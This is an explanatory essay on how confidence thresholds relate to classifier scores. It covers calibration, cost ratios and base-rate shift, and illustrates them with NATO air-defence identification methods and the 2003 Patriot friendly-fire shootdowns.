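# Confidence Thresholds Set by People and Scores Produced by Classifiers

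## What a confidence threshold asks of a classifier score

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or radar tracks into hostile and harmless. Most classifiers also give each case a score, often between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the value above which a score triggers an action, such as an alert on a hospital ward, a blocked payment or the launch of a missile. This person may be an engineer who has the test results at hand, or a commander or manager who thinks in percentages and has never looked into how the program computes its scores.

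Suppose an air-defence commander orders a crew to fire only above 90% confidence, and a classifier's score for an approaching aircraft reaches 0.9. The commander means that of the aircraft that look like this one, nine in ten should be hostile. The score is the output of a calculation. Whether it means the same thing depends on how closely such scores have matched the share of aircraft that were actually hostile, and on whether today's conditions resemble those in which the scores were checked.

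### From raw output to score

For each class, a neural network computes a raw number, the logit, which can take any value. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and K is the number of classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the largest softmax output as the network's confidence in its answer. With only two classes, hostile and harmless, the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of about 2.2 gives 0.9, because exp(2.2) is roughly 9 and 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. This calculation does not include how often such aircraft turn out to be hostile. The softmax guarantees only that the outputs add up to 1, as probabilities do.

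Training gives some reason to hope that a network's scores will match true probabilities. The usual training objective penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the score for the true class, and over a whole population this penalty is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. But a training set is only a sample of that population. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can lower the penalty by pushing the scores up, and the scores may then exceed the network's accuracy on new cases. The outputs of some other classifiers are even less like probabilities. A support vector machine, an older method, outputs the distance of a case from a dividing line, which somebody has to convert into a number between 0 and 1.

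### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, write the condition for two classes as

P(hostile | score = s) = s, for every s

If a classifier is calibrated, nine in ten of the aircraft it scores at 0.9 are hostile (the positive class in this example), as are three in ten of those it scores at 0.3. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a single case cannot confirm or refute it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with two cases that both score 0.7. The score is off by 0.3 for the case that belongs to the class and by 0.7 for the one that does not, however good the classifier is. A set of ten cases that score 0.7 is perfectly calibrated if seven of them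 belong to the class.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts into bins by their stated probability and gives the share of rainy outcomes in each bin. It rained on eight of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low. A reliability diagram plots this kind of table as a graph, with the average score in each bin on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that truly belonged to the class on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal represent calibrated scores, and points below it represent scores that are too high.

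A commander with a 90% threshold should look at the right-hand end of the reliability diagram, where there is often the least evidence. In the 1920 table, only one of the 123 forecasts was above 90%. It rained that time, but a single case is almost no evidence of how reliable such forecasts are. Even a hundred checked cases with a true frequency of 90% leave a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. A basic reliability diagram does not show how many cases each point is based on, so the reader has to ask for the counts separately.

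Engineers often compress the diagram into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between score and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency in bin − average score in bin|

Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy example of 30 cases in five bins. In the top bin, with scores of 0.9 and 1.0, both cases belonged to the class, so the gap between the average score and the proportion that belonged is only 0.05. In the bin below it, the scores average 0.77 but only two of seven cases belonged, a gap of 0.48. The ECE of the whole set is 0.19, which is of little help in picking a threshold. On this tiny sample, a threshold of 0.9 would have worked and one of 0.7 would have done badly, but the ECE is the same for both. The ECE also changes with the number of bins.

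With three or more classes, the result of a calibration test depends on which scores the tester checked. The definition that Guo and colleagues use covers only the highest score for each case, whichever class it belongs to. Suppose that "hostile" verdicts at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, "friendly" verdicts at 0.9 are always right, and the two are equally common. Together, verdicts at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, so the classifier passes. But the commander's order concerns the hostile verdicts, which fall well short of 90%. Silva Filho and colleagues use the term classwise calibration for a stricter condition that rules this out by testing each class separately.

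The other problem remains even when there are only two classes. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) stresses that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. Suppose half of the aircraft scoring 0.9 are of a kind that is hostile 99% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that is hostile 81% of the time. The average is 90%, so the score is calibrated, but half of the aircraft with that score have a probability of being hostile below the commander's limit. Because the two kinds share a score, adjusting the threshold cannot separate them, and only a classifier that uses whatever distinguishes them can.

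### Where the 90% comes from

A threshold expresses a judgement about the costs of error. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, L_false the loss from firing on a harmless one, and L_miss the loss from letting a hostile one pass. If correct decisions cost nothing, firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Firing is the better choice when the second exceeds the first, which rearranges to

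p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version, which also allows for correct decisions that have costs. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. The formula can also be used in reverse to convert a stated percentage into a ratio of harms. A threshold of 90% is right if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 99% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. A commander who says "90%" has therefore treated friendly fire, such as Patriot missile batteries caused in Iraq in 2003, as nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not the commander thought of it that way.

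The same reading works for thresholds well below one half. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the example of statins, which doctors prescribe against heart disease, with a risk threshold of 7.5%. This threshold implies that the drug helps a person who would otherwise fall ill about twelve times as much as it harms a person who would not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose building the ratio into examinations for language models. If the instruction is to answer only above 90% confidence, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses nine.

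A single threshold works for all cases only if the ratio of harms is the same in each. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. An air-defence crew that may meet both small drones and airliners has a similar problem, because nobody would consider mistakenly firing at a drone as harmful as mistakenly firing at an airliner.

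### Three readings of the same order

The cost formula applies to each case separately. Under it, the crew should leave alone any aircraft whose own probability of being hostile is below 90%, so 90% is the lowest probability at which they should act. But a person who says "90% confidence" may instead mean precision, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, so that at least ninety of every hundred shots hit something hostile. Or they may mean an error rate, for instance that the system should wrongly flag no more than 10% of harmless aircraft. A system can meet one of these three requirements and fail another.

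Suppose a crew has fired on 100 aircraft, of which 80 had a 0.98 probability of being hostile and 20 had a 0.60 probability. The expected number of hostile aircraft is 78.4 + 12 = 90.4, so the batch has a precision of about 90%, and an officer who audits the results would find that the crew obeyed the order. But the 80 strong cases raise the average enough to hide that a fifth of the shots were at aircraft far below 90%. If one false alarm counts as much as nine misses, those 20 shots were not justified, because they bring eight expected false alarms, equivalent to 72 misses, and prevent only 12 expected misses.

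The implication holds in the other direction: if every case is above 90%, so is their average. He, He and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They also point out that it describes an ideal, in which the probabilities are the true ones and the system follows the rule exactly. Their own experiment fell short of that ideal. They trained language models to answer or decline a question according to a confidence target in the prompt. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller of their two models declined about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model's behaviour changed in the right direction, but its average accuracy on the answered questions was still about nine points below the target.

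An error rate is further from what the commander means than precision is, because it doesn't account for how common hostile aircraft are. If 100 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a system that flags 90% of the hostile ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones is 90% accurate. But it flags 90 hostile aircraft and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so only half of its flags are right.

### What can change after the test

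The share of hostile tracks among all tracks is a base rate. A classifier is calibrated relative to a population with a particular base rate and mix of cases, and Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that it is unlikely to stay calibrated on a different population. Any difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is now applied to is called distribution shift. Different kinds of distribution shift call for different responses.

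In a base-rate shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, call this label shift and consider it a reasonable assumption in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. A pandemic makes the disease more common but does not change its symptoms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the truth does not. A radar moved to another coast detects different types of aircraft at different heights, but an aircraft with any given set of readings is as likely to be hostile as it would have been at the old site. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. If attackers begin to fly along civilian air routes, readings that used to indicate an airliner no longer do.

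A covariate shift can make a classifier's scores inaccurate even though the true probability for any given set of readings stays the same. Of the aircraft that shared a score of 0.9, half were 99% likely to be hostile and half were 81% likely. If four of the second kind appear at the new site for every one of the first, only about 85% of the aircraft scored 0.9 will be hostile, although nothing about either kind has changed. A network may also be wrong about kinds of aircraft that were rare in its training data.

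These shifts can be hard for an operator to tell apart. Suppose scores above 0.9 become twice as common within a week. An attack may have begun, bringing more hostile aircraft, in which case a score of 0.9 now means a more than 90% chance that the aircraft is hostile. Or a friendly squadron may have arrived with a new type of aircraft that resembles a hostile one on radar, in which case the chance is less than 90%. The operator can't tell which from the scores alone, and the two explanations call for opposite corrections. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe reasoning about uncertainty in new conditions as "hopeless" without further information about the type of shift.

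### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, and somebody knows the old and the new one, there is an exact correction. It is easiest in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Odds of 9 mean nine to one, or 90%. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

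The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is harmless. It depends on how each class looks and not on how common the class is, so it survives a change of base rate. A calibrated score s mixes the likelihood ratio with the base rate b of the data behind it. Dividing out the old base rate and multiplying in the new one, b′, gives

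new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − b) / b] × [b′ / (1 − b′)]

Suppose an aircraft scores 0.9 on a classifier calibrated on data in which half the aircraft were hostile. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and the old base rate to odds of 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If only 10% of the aircraft at the new post are hostile, the prior odds there are 1 to 9. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives even odds. A crew that follows the order exactly will therefore fire on an aircraft that scores exactly 0.9, even though the chance that it is hostile is only 50%.

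To reach a true 90% at the new post, the odds after the evidence must be 9, so the likelihood ratio must be 81, which is a score of 81/82, or about 0.988, on the old scale. The same calculation gives the following figures for other base rates, all for a classifier calibrated at 50%.

| Base rate where the classifier is used | What a score of 0.9 means | Score needed for a true 90% |
|---|---|---|
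| 50% | 90% | 0.900 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.973 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.988 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.994 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.999 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equivalent method that doesn't use odds. It multiplies each class's score by the class's new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the aircraft at 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.18 for hostile and 0.1 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.18 for harmless, which is again an even split.

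When one class is rare, developers often balance the training set by adding or reweighting examples of that class, so that the program has enough to learn from. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, observe that many medical scores come from data deliberately made more balanced than the patients being scored. The scores then reflect the base rate of the training set or, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) adds, the one implied by the weights the developers gave the classes. An engineer's choice about how to assemble a dataset can therefore change the meaning of an order a commander gives years later, without either of them noticing.

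Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that the scores are true probabilities at the old base rate and that only the base rate has changed. The correction also requires knowing the new base rate, which in air defence can jump within minutes at the start of a raid. The result is sensitive to errors in that rate. If a crew raises its threshold to 0.988 because it believes 10% of tracks are hostile, but the real figure is 5%, a track scoring exactly at the threshold has an 81% chance of being hostile instead of the intended 90%.

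### Why good ranking is not enough

Test reports on classifiers often give the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of hostile aircraft detected against the share of harmless aircraft wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hostile aircraft scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every hostile aircraft scores higher than every harmless one. The AUC is a useful measure of this ranking, but it doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that an aircraft is hostile.

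Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all the logits of a calibrated two-class network squares the odds behind each score, so an aircraft with a true probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, moves to odds of 9 to 1 and a score of 0.9. The order of the aircraft stays the same, and so does the AUC, but a threshold of 0.9 now lets through every aircraft with a true probability above 75%. Elkan reports the same pattern in naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly while giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

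Good ranking makes the fault repairable. If the observed frequency rises steadily with the score, as it does for the network with doubled logits, it passes 90% at some score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold to that score works exactly as well as recalibration, which converts all the scores into probabilities. Flores and colleagues add that for a single fixed decision, the scores need to be right only at the threshold, and the others can be wrong as long as they fall on the correct side of it. Either way, somebody needs labelled cases from the conditions of use to find the right threshold, and has to find it again when the costs or the base rate change.

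Calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. A program that gives every aircraft a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, and its ECE is zero. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, the program scores every aircraft at 0.1, and a crew under orders to fire only above 90% would never fire.

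## NATO identification rules and target-recognition scores designed as probabilities

In the 1990s, NATO engineers began work on the Identification Data Combining Process, an identification method that keeps the base rate separate from the threshold. Staff enter the expected mix of forces and how serious each kind of error would be as separate numbers, and a computer calculates how strong the evidence has to be. A NATO standardisation agreement, STANAG 4162, defines the method. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000), describe the draft standard and a prototype they built for a German air-defence control centre. A sales catalogue lists *STANAG 4162* (2009) as superseded by a newer edition, apparently from 2023, so NATO still seems to be maintaining the standard.

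### From a sensor report to a recommended identity

Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018) describes Airbus's implementation of the calculation. The computer first assigns each report to a track. It then looks the report up in a table called the source probability matrix, which gives the probability of each possible report for each kind of object the sensor can distinguish.

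Identification friend or foe (IFF), for example, is a radio system that queries an aircraft and checks for a coded reply. It can only distinguish aircraft with a working transponder from those without one. If it gets no reply from 10% of aircraft with a working transponder and from all aircraft without one, the entries for "no reply" are 0.1 and 1.

These numbers describe only the equipment. A second table, the mapping matrix, links them to friendly and hostile aircraft by giving the share of each side's aircraft that have a working transponder. If 90% of friendly aircraft have one and no hostile aircraft do, the probability of no reply is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 for a friendly aircraft and 1 for a hostile one, a likelihood ratio of about 5. If poor maintenance cuts the 90% to 60%, the ratio falls to about 2, and the lack of a reply becomes much weaker evidence of a hostile aircraft even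 though the ground equipment works as well as before. Bodenmüller's system can hold several mapping matrices for different conditions, such as a jammed radar, but somebody has to know when the conditions have changed.

The computer does this for every source and multiplies the results for each class. It then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each class, such as enemy military or non-aligned civil. The base rates come from the force mix ratio, a set of numbers giving the expected share of each class in the area.

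The last table holds losses. It has an entry for every combination of true class and declared identity, and the identities include friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. For each identity, the computer calculates

risk of declaring identity i = Σ (probability of class k) × (loss if the declaration is i and the truth is k)

and recommends the identity with the lowest risk. This extends the cost formula for firing to a choice among several labels. An order to act only above 90% becomes a pair of losses in the ratio of nine to one. The order then keeps its meaning when the base rate changes, as long as somebody updates the force mix ratio.

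### How much evidence a 90% threshold needs

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, works through a similar calculation for American air and missile defence, with invented figures. The four sources are IFF, a visual observer, a system that recognises aircraft without their cooperation, and a data network that shares tracks between units. Together they can produce 54 combinations of reports, which Ralston ranks by likelihood ratio. The ranking depends only on how well the sensors perform, while the base rate and the costs of error alone determine the point in it at which "hostile" becomes the best declaration.

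If nine in ten aircraft are friendly, Ralston's costs require a likelihood ratio of 81, the same as a 90% threshold at that base rate. Only two of the 54 combinations reach it. In both, the aircraft doesn't answer IFF, and the observer and the recognition system report it as hostile. The network reports "hostile" in one and "unknown" in the other. One or the other occurs for 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friendly ones. Most of the remaining hostile aircraft are labeled "unknown, assume enemy", which does not normally lead to immediate engagement.

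Ralston then raises the friendly share to 99%, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The required likelihood ratio rises to 891, but the four sources together can produce a ratio of at most 270. Even when every source indicates a hostile aircraft, the probability that it is hostile is only about 73%, so the best rule is never to declare "hostile". A crew with the same sensors and the same order would therefore fire on some aircraft at the start of the campaign and on none a few days later.

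A rule in words cannot adjust in this way. Suppose the crew has learned to fire whenever one of the two passing combinations appears. When 10% of aircraft are hostile, about 96% of the crew's shots are at hostile aircraft. When 1% are hostile, this falls to about 68%, and the crew cannot tell that from the wording of the rule.

Ralston also considers limiting error rates so that the system may declare no more than 1% of friendly aircraft hostile and no more than 1% of hostile aircraft friendly. If the system can't make either declaration within these limits, it makes none, which happens much of the time with mediocre sensors. The limit does not guarantee precision either. At the 1% limit, the four sources identify about half of the hostile aircraft, so if only 1% of aircraft are hostile, about two in three "hostile" declarations are wrong.

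These figures all assume that the sources err independently. Ralston points out that a data network may pass on earlier sightings, so multiplying its report by the others can count some evidence twice. Suppose the network's "hostile" report only repeats the observer's. Its likelihood ratio of 4 should then be left out, which lowers the combined ratio from 270 to 67.5. If 10% of aircraft are hostile, the true probability is about 88%, just below the threshold, but the computer shows 97%. The 2009 edition of the NATO standard has a chapter on how to combine sources that depend on one another.

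### Who supplies the numbers

Ralston considers the sensor figures the most critical input and probably the hardest to get. Sensor performance varies with range, altitude and angle of view, and nobody is likely to measure every combination, so a panel of experts may have to estimate the rest. Intelligence staff estimate the force mix ratio when they prepare for an operation. Commanders supply the loss values and have to weigh such things as the political consequences of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

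These inputs can change at very different speeds. The NATO process requires a separate loss table for each combination of circumstances, such as alert state and the aircraft's position, and the computer can switch tables at once when tension rises or an aircraft enters a self-defence zone. Revising a sensor matrix properly takes new tests. None of these papers proposes a way to estimate the force mix ratio from live traffic, although a raid can change it within minutes. Bodenmüller's system compares the combined sensor evidence with the force mix ratio and can alert the operator when the two conflict strongly. Either an outdated ratio or a faulty sensor could cause the alert, and the operator has to find out which.

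Stroscher and Schneider examined how much imprecise inputs affect the result and found the answer "satisfactory" when the sensors are known and contribute at least something to identification. This is plausible where the evidence is overwhelming. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the probability that an aircraft is hostile is above 99.8% whether 5% or 10% of all aircraft are hostile. The finding is least reassuring for aircraft near the threshold. If an aircraft just reaches a 90% threshold on the assumption that 10% are hostile, but only 5% are, the true probability is about 81%.

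The prototype ran on simulated and live data. Stroscher and Schneider warn that live data behave differently from what the specifications suggest, and they recommend intensive test periods to tune the system. Bodenmüller could not publish results for security reasons, but reports that the identifications matched what military operators expected. This is useful evidence that the system follows doctrine, but testing calibration would also require a record of what the aircraft turned out to be. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, address the related problem of telling operators how far they can rely on a result.

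### A neural network's score inside the process

The original process uses tables to turn simple reports into probabilities. Bodenmüller adds another source, a program that recognises targets in camera images, partly with a neural network. Its output is "already a probability distribution", so the system skips the source probability matrix and uses the output as a set of likelihoods.

This shortcut can go wrong even if the scores are calibrated, because a calibrated score, unlike a likelihood, already includes a base rate. Suppose 10% of the vehicles in the program's training images were hostile, and its scores are calibrated for that mix. In an area with the same mix, a vehicle scoring 0.9 has a 90% chance of being hostile. But the process treats 0.9 and 0.1 as likelihoods with a ratio of 9 and multiplies this by prior odds of 1 to 9, which counts the base rate twice and gives a probability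 of 50%. The shortcut is harmless if the classes were equally common in the training data, but Bodenmüller does not specify the training mix.

Radars that track moving vehicles on the ground raise a similar difficulty. Some send a class with a "target classification probability". The system assigns this number to the named class and divides the remainder equally among the others. Suppose the radar reports 0.9 for a class that makes up 10% of the vehicles in the area. The final probability is 50% if there are two classes on the list, but 83% if there are six, because each of the other five then gets only 0.02. Splitting the remainder equally makes sense if the radar's maker calculated the number for a population in which all the classes are equally common. Bodenmüller advises asking the vendor what the number means.

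### Confidence in a single declaration, and the option of making none

A developer tests a recognition system on many cases and reports averages, while a pilot or gunner has to act on one declaration at a time. In the US Air Force dissertation *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, Leap (2008) tries to connect the two through the principle that the user's confidence in individual declarations should, on average, equal the developer's confidence in the system.

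A system that must always answer responds the same way whether its probability estimate is just over one half or close to one. The usual remedy is to let it decline to answer when the estimate is below some limit, and wait for more evidence. Leap calls this a non-declaration and points out that it still allows only two levels of confidence, none and complete. Leap's dissertation replaces the jump between them with a quadratic curve. A system could use the curve as the probability of making a declaration and decide each case by a random draw, but Leap expects most users to dislike "rolling the dice". Users can instead choose a threshold on the curve. A higher threshold makes the remaining declarations more trustworthy but leaves more objects undeclared.

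A confidence value of this kind is no longer a probability. For instance, if confidence rises with the square of the probability's distance from 0.5 and reaches 1 at certainty, a probability of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.64, and a confidence of 0.9 requires a probability of about 0.97. A commander who asks for "90% confidence" needs to know which scale the system displays.

Leap also discusses how to score confidence values across many cases. Parker and colleagues had proposed a measure called confidence error, for which the ideal confidence value is the true probability of the class. Doubling a network's logits pushes its scores away from the true probabilities, which should change a measure like confidence error but leaves the AUC unchanged. Leap proves that training a network to minimise squared error also minimises a binned version of confidence error, so that in the limit the outputs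 are the true probabilities. A real training set may fall well short of that limit, as with the training objective that Guo and colleagues analysed. Leap also acknowledges that users often field a system in an environment "quite different" from the one in which it was developed.

A classifier can also give a high score to an object of a type missing from its training data. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a network trained only on tanks and trucks must divide its probability between them even when the camera shows a combine harvester, and one of them may score high enough to pass the threshold. Leap adds a separate detector for such "out-of-library" objects, and this detector can also return no decision.

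### One body of evidence, five sets of probabilities

Some engineers concluded that incomplete evidence should not be expressed as probabilities. In the theory of belief functions, a source can assign weight to a set of possibilities, such as "friendly or neutral", without dividing that weight between them. The belief in an identity is the weight assigned to it alone, and its plausibility is the total weight of every set that includes it. The true probability should lie between the two. But applying a threshold requires a single number, so somebody has to choose a rule for dividing the shared weight.

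Sudano (2015), in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events*, shows how much the probabilities depend on the rule for dividing shared weight. In a combat-identification example, the possible identities are friend, neutral, unknown and hostile. The evidence gives "hostile" a belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.26, and assigns a weight of 0.04 to the set "friend or hostile". Splitting that weight equally gives "hostile" 0.02, while splitting it in proportion to the beliefs in "friend" (0.16) and "hostile" (0.02) gives "hostile" only about 0.004. Sudano applies five rules to the same evidence and shows a human operator every identity with a probability above 0.0455.

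| Rule for dividing the shared weight | Friend | Neutral | Unknown | Hostile | Identities displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.398 | 0.343 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 4 |
| All shared weight pooled, then divided by plausibility | 0.402 | 0.352 | 0.139 | 0.106 | 4 |
| Each set divided by plausibility | 0.454 | 0.361 | 0.118 | 0.067 | 4 |
| Each set divided by belief | 0.518 | 0.405 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 3 |
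| Each set divided by the resulting probabilities, repeated until they settle | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 2 |

Under the last rule, "hostile" disappears from the operator's screen, although no sensor has reported anything new. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.0455 is right when hiding the true identity is about 21 times as bad as displaying a false one. Even if that judgement is sound, the threshold can't reflect it consistently when the probability of "hostile" ranges from 4% to 11% depending on the rule. Sudano favours rules that quickly push small probabilities below the threshold, because they leave the operator fewer options to consider. A single example without a known true identity can't show which rule is best calibrated. Sudano also suggests switching between rules as evidence accumulates, which would change the meaning of a fixed threshold during an engagement.

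A Bayesian would reply that the dividing rule acts as a base rate, because an equal split assumes that friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common within the set. The NATO process makes the force mix ratio an explicit input so that an intelligence officer can dispute it.

The argument for belief functions is stronger when the list of possibilities may be incomplete. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) illustrates this with two doctors. One thinks a patient's headaches are 99% likely to come from a migraine and 1% likely to come from a stroke. The other gives 99% to allergies and 1% to a stroke. Each gives no probability to the cause the other thinks most likely, so standard Bayesian combination leaves only the stroke, with a probability of 100%. The transferable belief model, a version of belief-function theory, gives the stroke a weight of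 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to none of the listed causes. If an aircraft's type were not on the list, a warning like this would be far more useful than a confident misidentification.

But the Bayesian result depends heavily on the two zeros. If each doctor moves 0.1 percentage points from their own favourite diagnosis to the other doctor's favourite, and the three causes are equally common to begin with, the probability of a stroke drops from 100% to about 5%. The NATO process also alerts the operator when sources contradict each other, and Bodenmüller's list of aircraft categories ends with "other air target" to cover the unexpected.

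Belief functions do not make the threshold safe either. Before a decision, Farrell's method converts the weights into probabilities by leaving out the unassigned 99.99% and rescaling the rest. In the doctors' case this gives 0.0001/0.0001, so the probability of stroke returns to 100% and would pass any threshold. The unassigned weight is useful as a warning only if the system displays it or tests it separately. A Bayesian "other" category avoids this rescaling, but it requires estimates of how often each sensor would report "fighter" or "bomber" when it detects an unlisted object. Engineers have no test data for such objects.

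## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The NATO process keeps the expected mix of aircraft as a separate number that staff can revise. Published accounts of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, describe no such input. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's computer compared each radar track with preset criteria and showed the crew a symbol for the type of object it matched. The symbol for an enemy missile twice led crews to shoot down a friendly aircraft, first a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew in total.

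Patriot used rules to classify targets, and no published source shows that it gave the crew a probability. The shootdowns are therefore evidence about cut-offs and base rates, but not about how a machine-learned classifier's score drifts.

### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

On the night of 22 March, RAF Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Tornado had just begun its descent when the missile hit it at nearly 18,000 feet.

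The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The descending Tornado met its criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many types of such missiles in existence worldwide. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests that they were broad because the Army stations Patriot all over the world and the system has to detect whatever it may meet there.

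Broad criteria work like a low threshold because they miss few missiles but mistake more aircraft for missiles. In a country whose enemy fired such missiles every night, the same symbol would have been much more likely to be correct.

The lack of an IFF reply may have looked like stronger evidence than it was because, as in the NATO process, a missing reply means less the more often friendly aircraft fail to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The crew could also easily have counted the missing reply twice. It was already one of the criteria behind the symbol on their screen, so an unanswered query could seem to confirm the symbol while adding little new information.

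The RAF board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to get. It also thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

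According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of Patriot crews after the war. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew that can recheck a track within a minute can hardly do so within ten seconds.

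### An F/A-18 and a false missile track

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Patriot radars near Karbala in central Iraq showed a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account there was no missile, and the track came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because of the precaution introduced after the first shootdown, this order led to a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic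 missile and locked on to an F/A-18 that happened to be there.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. Two batteries and the command post mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command post ordered the launch of two interceptors. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third account, by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". The dispute may never be settled, because none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who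 had travelled with the unit.

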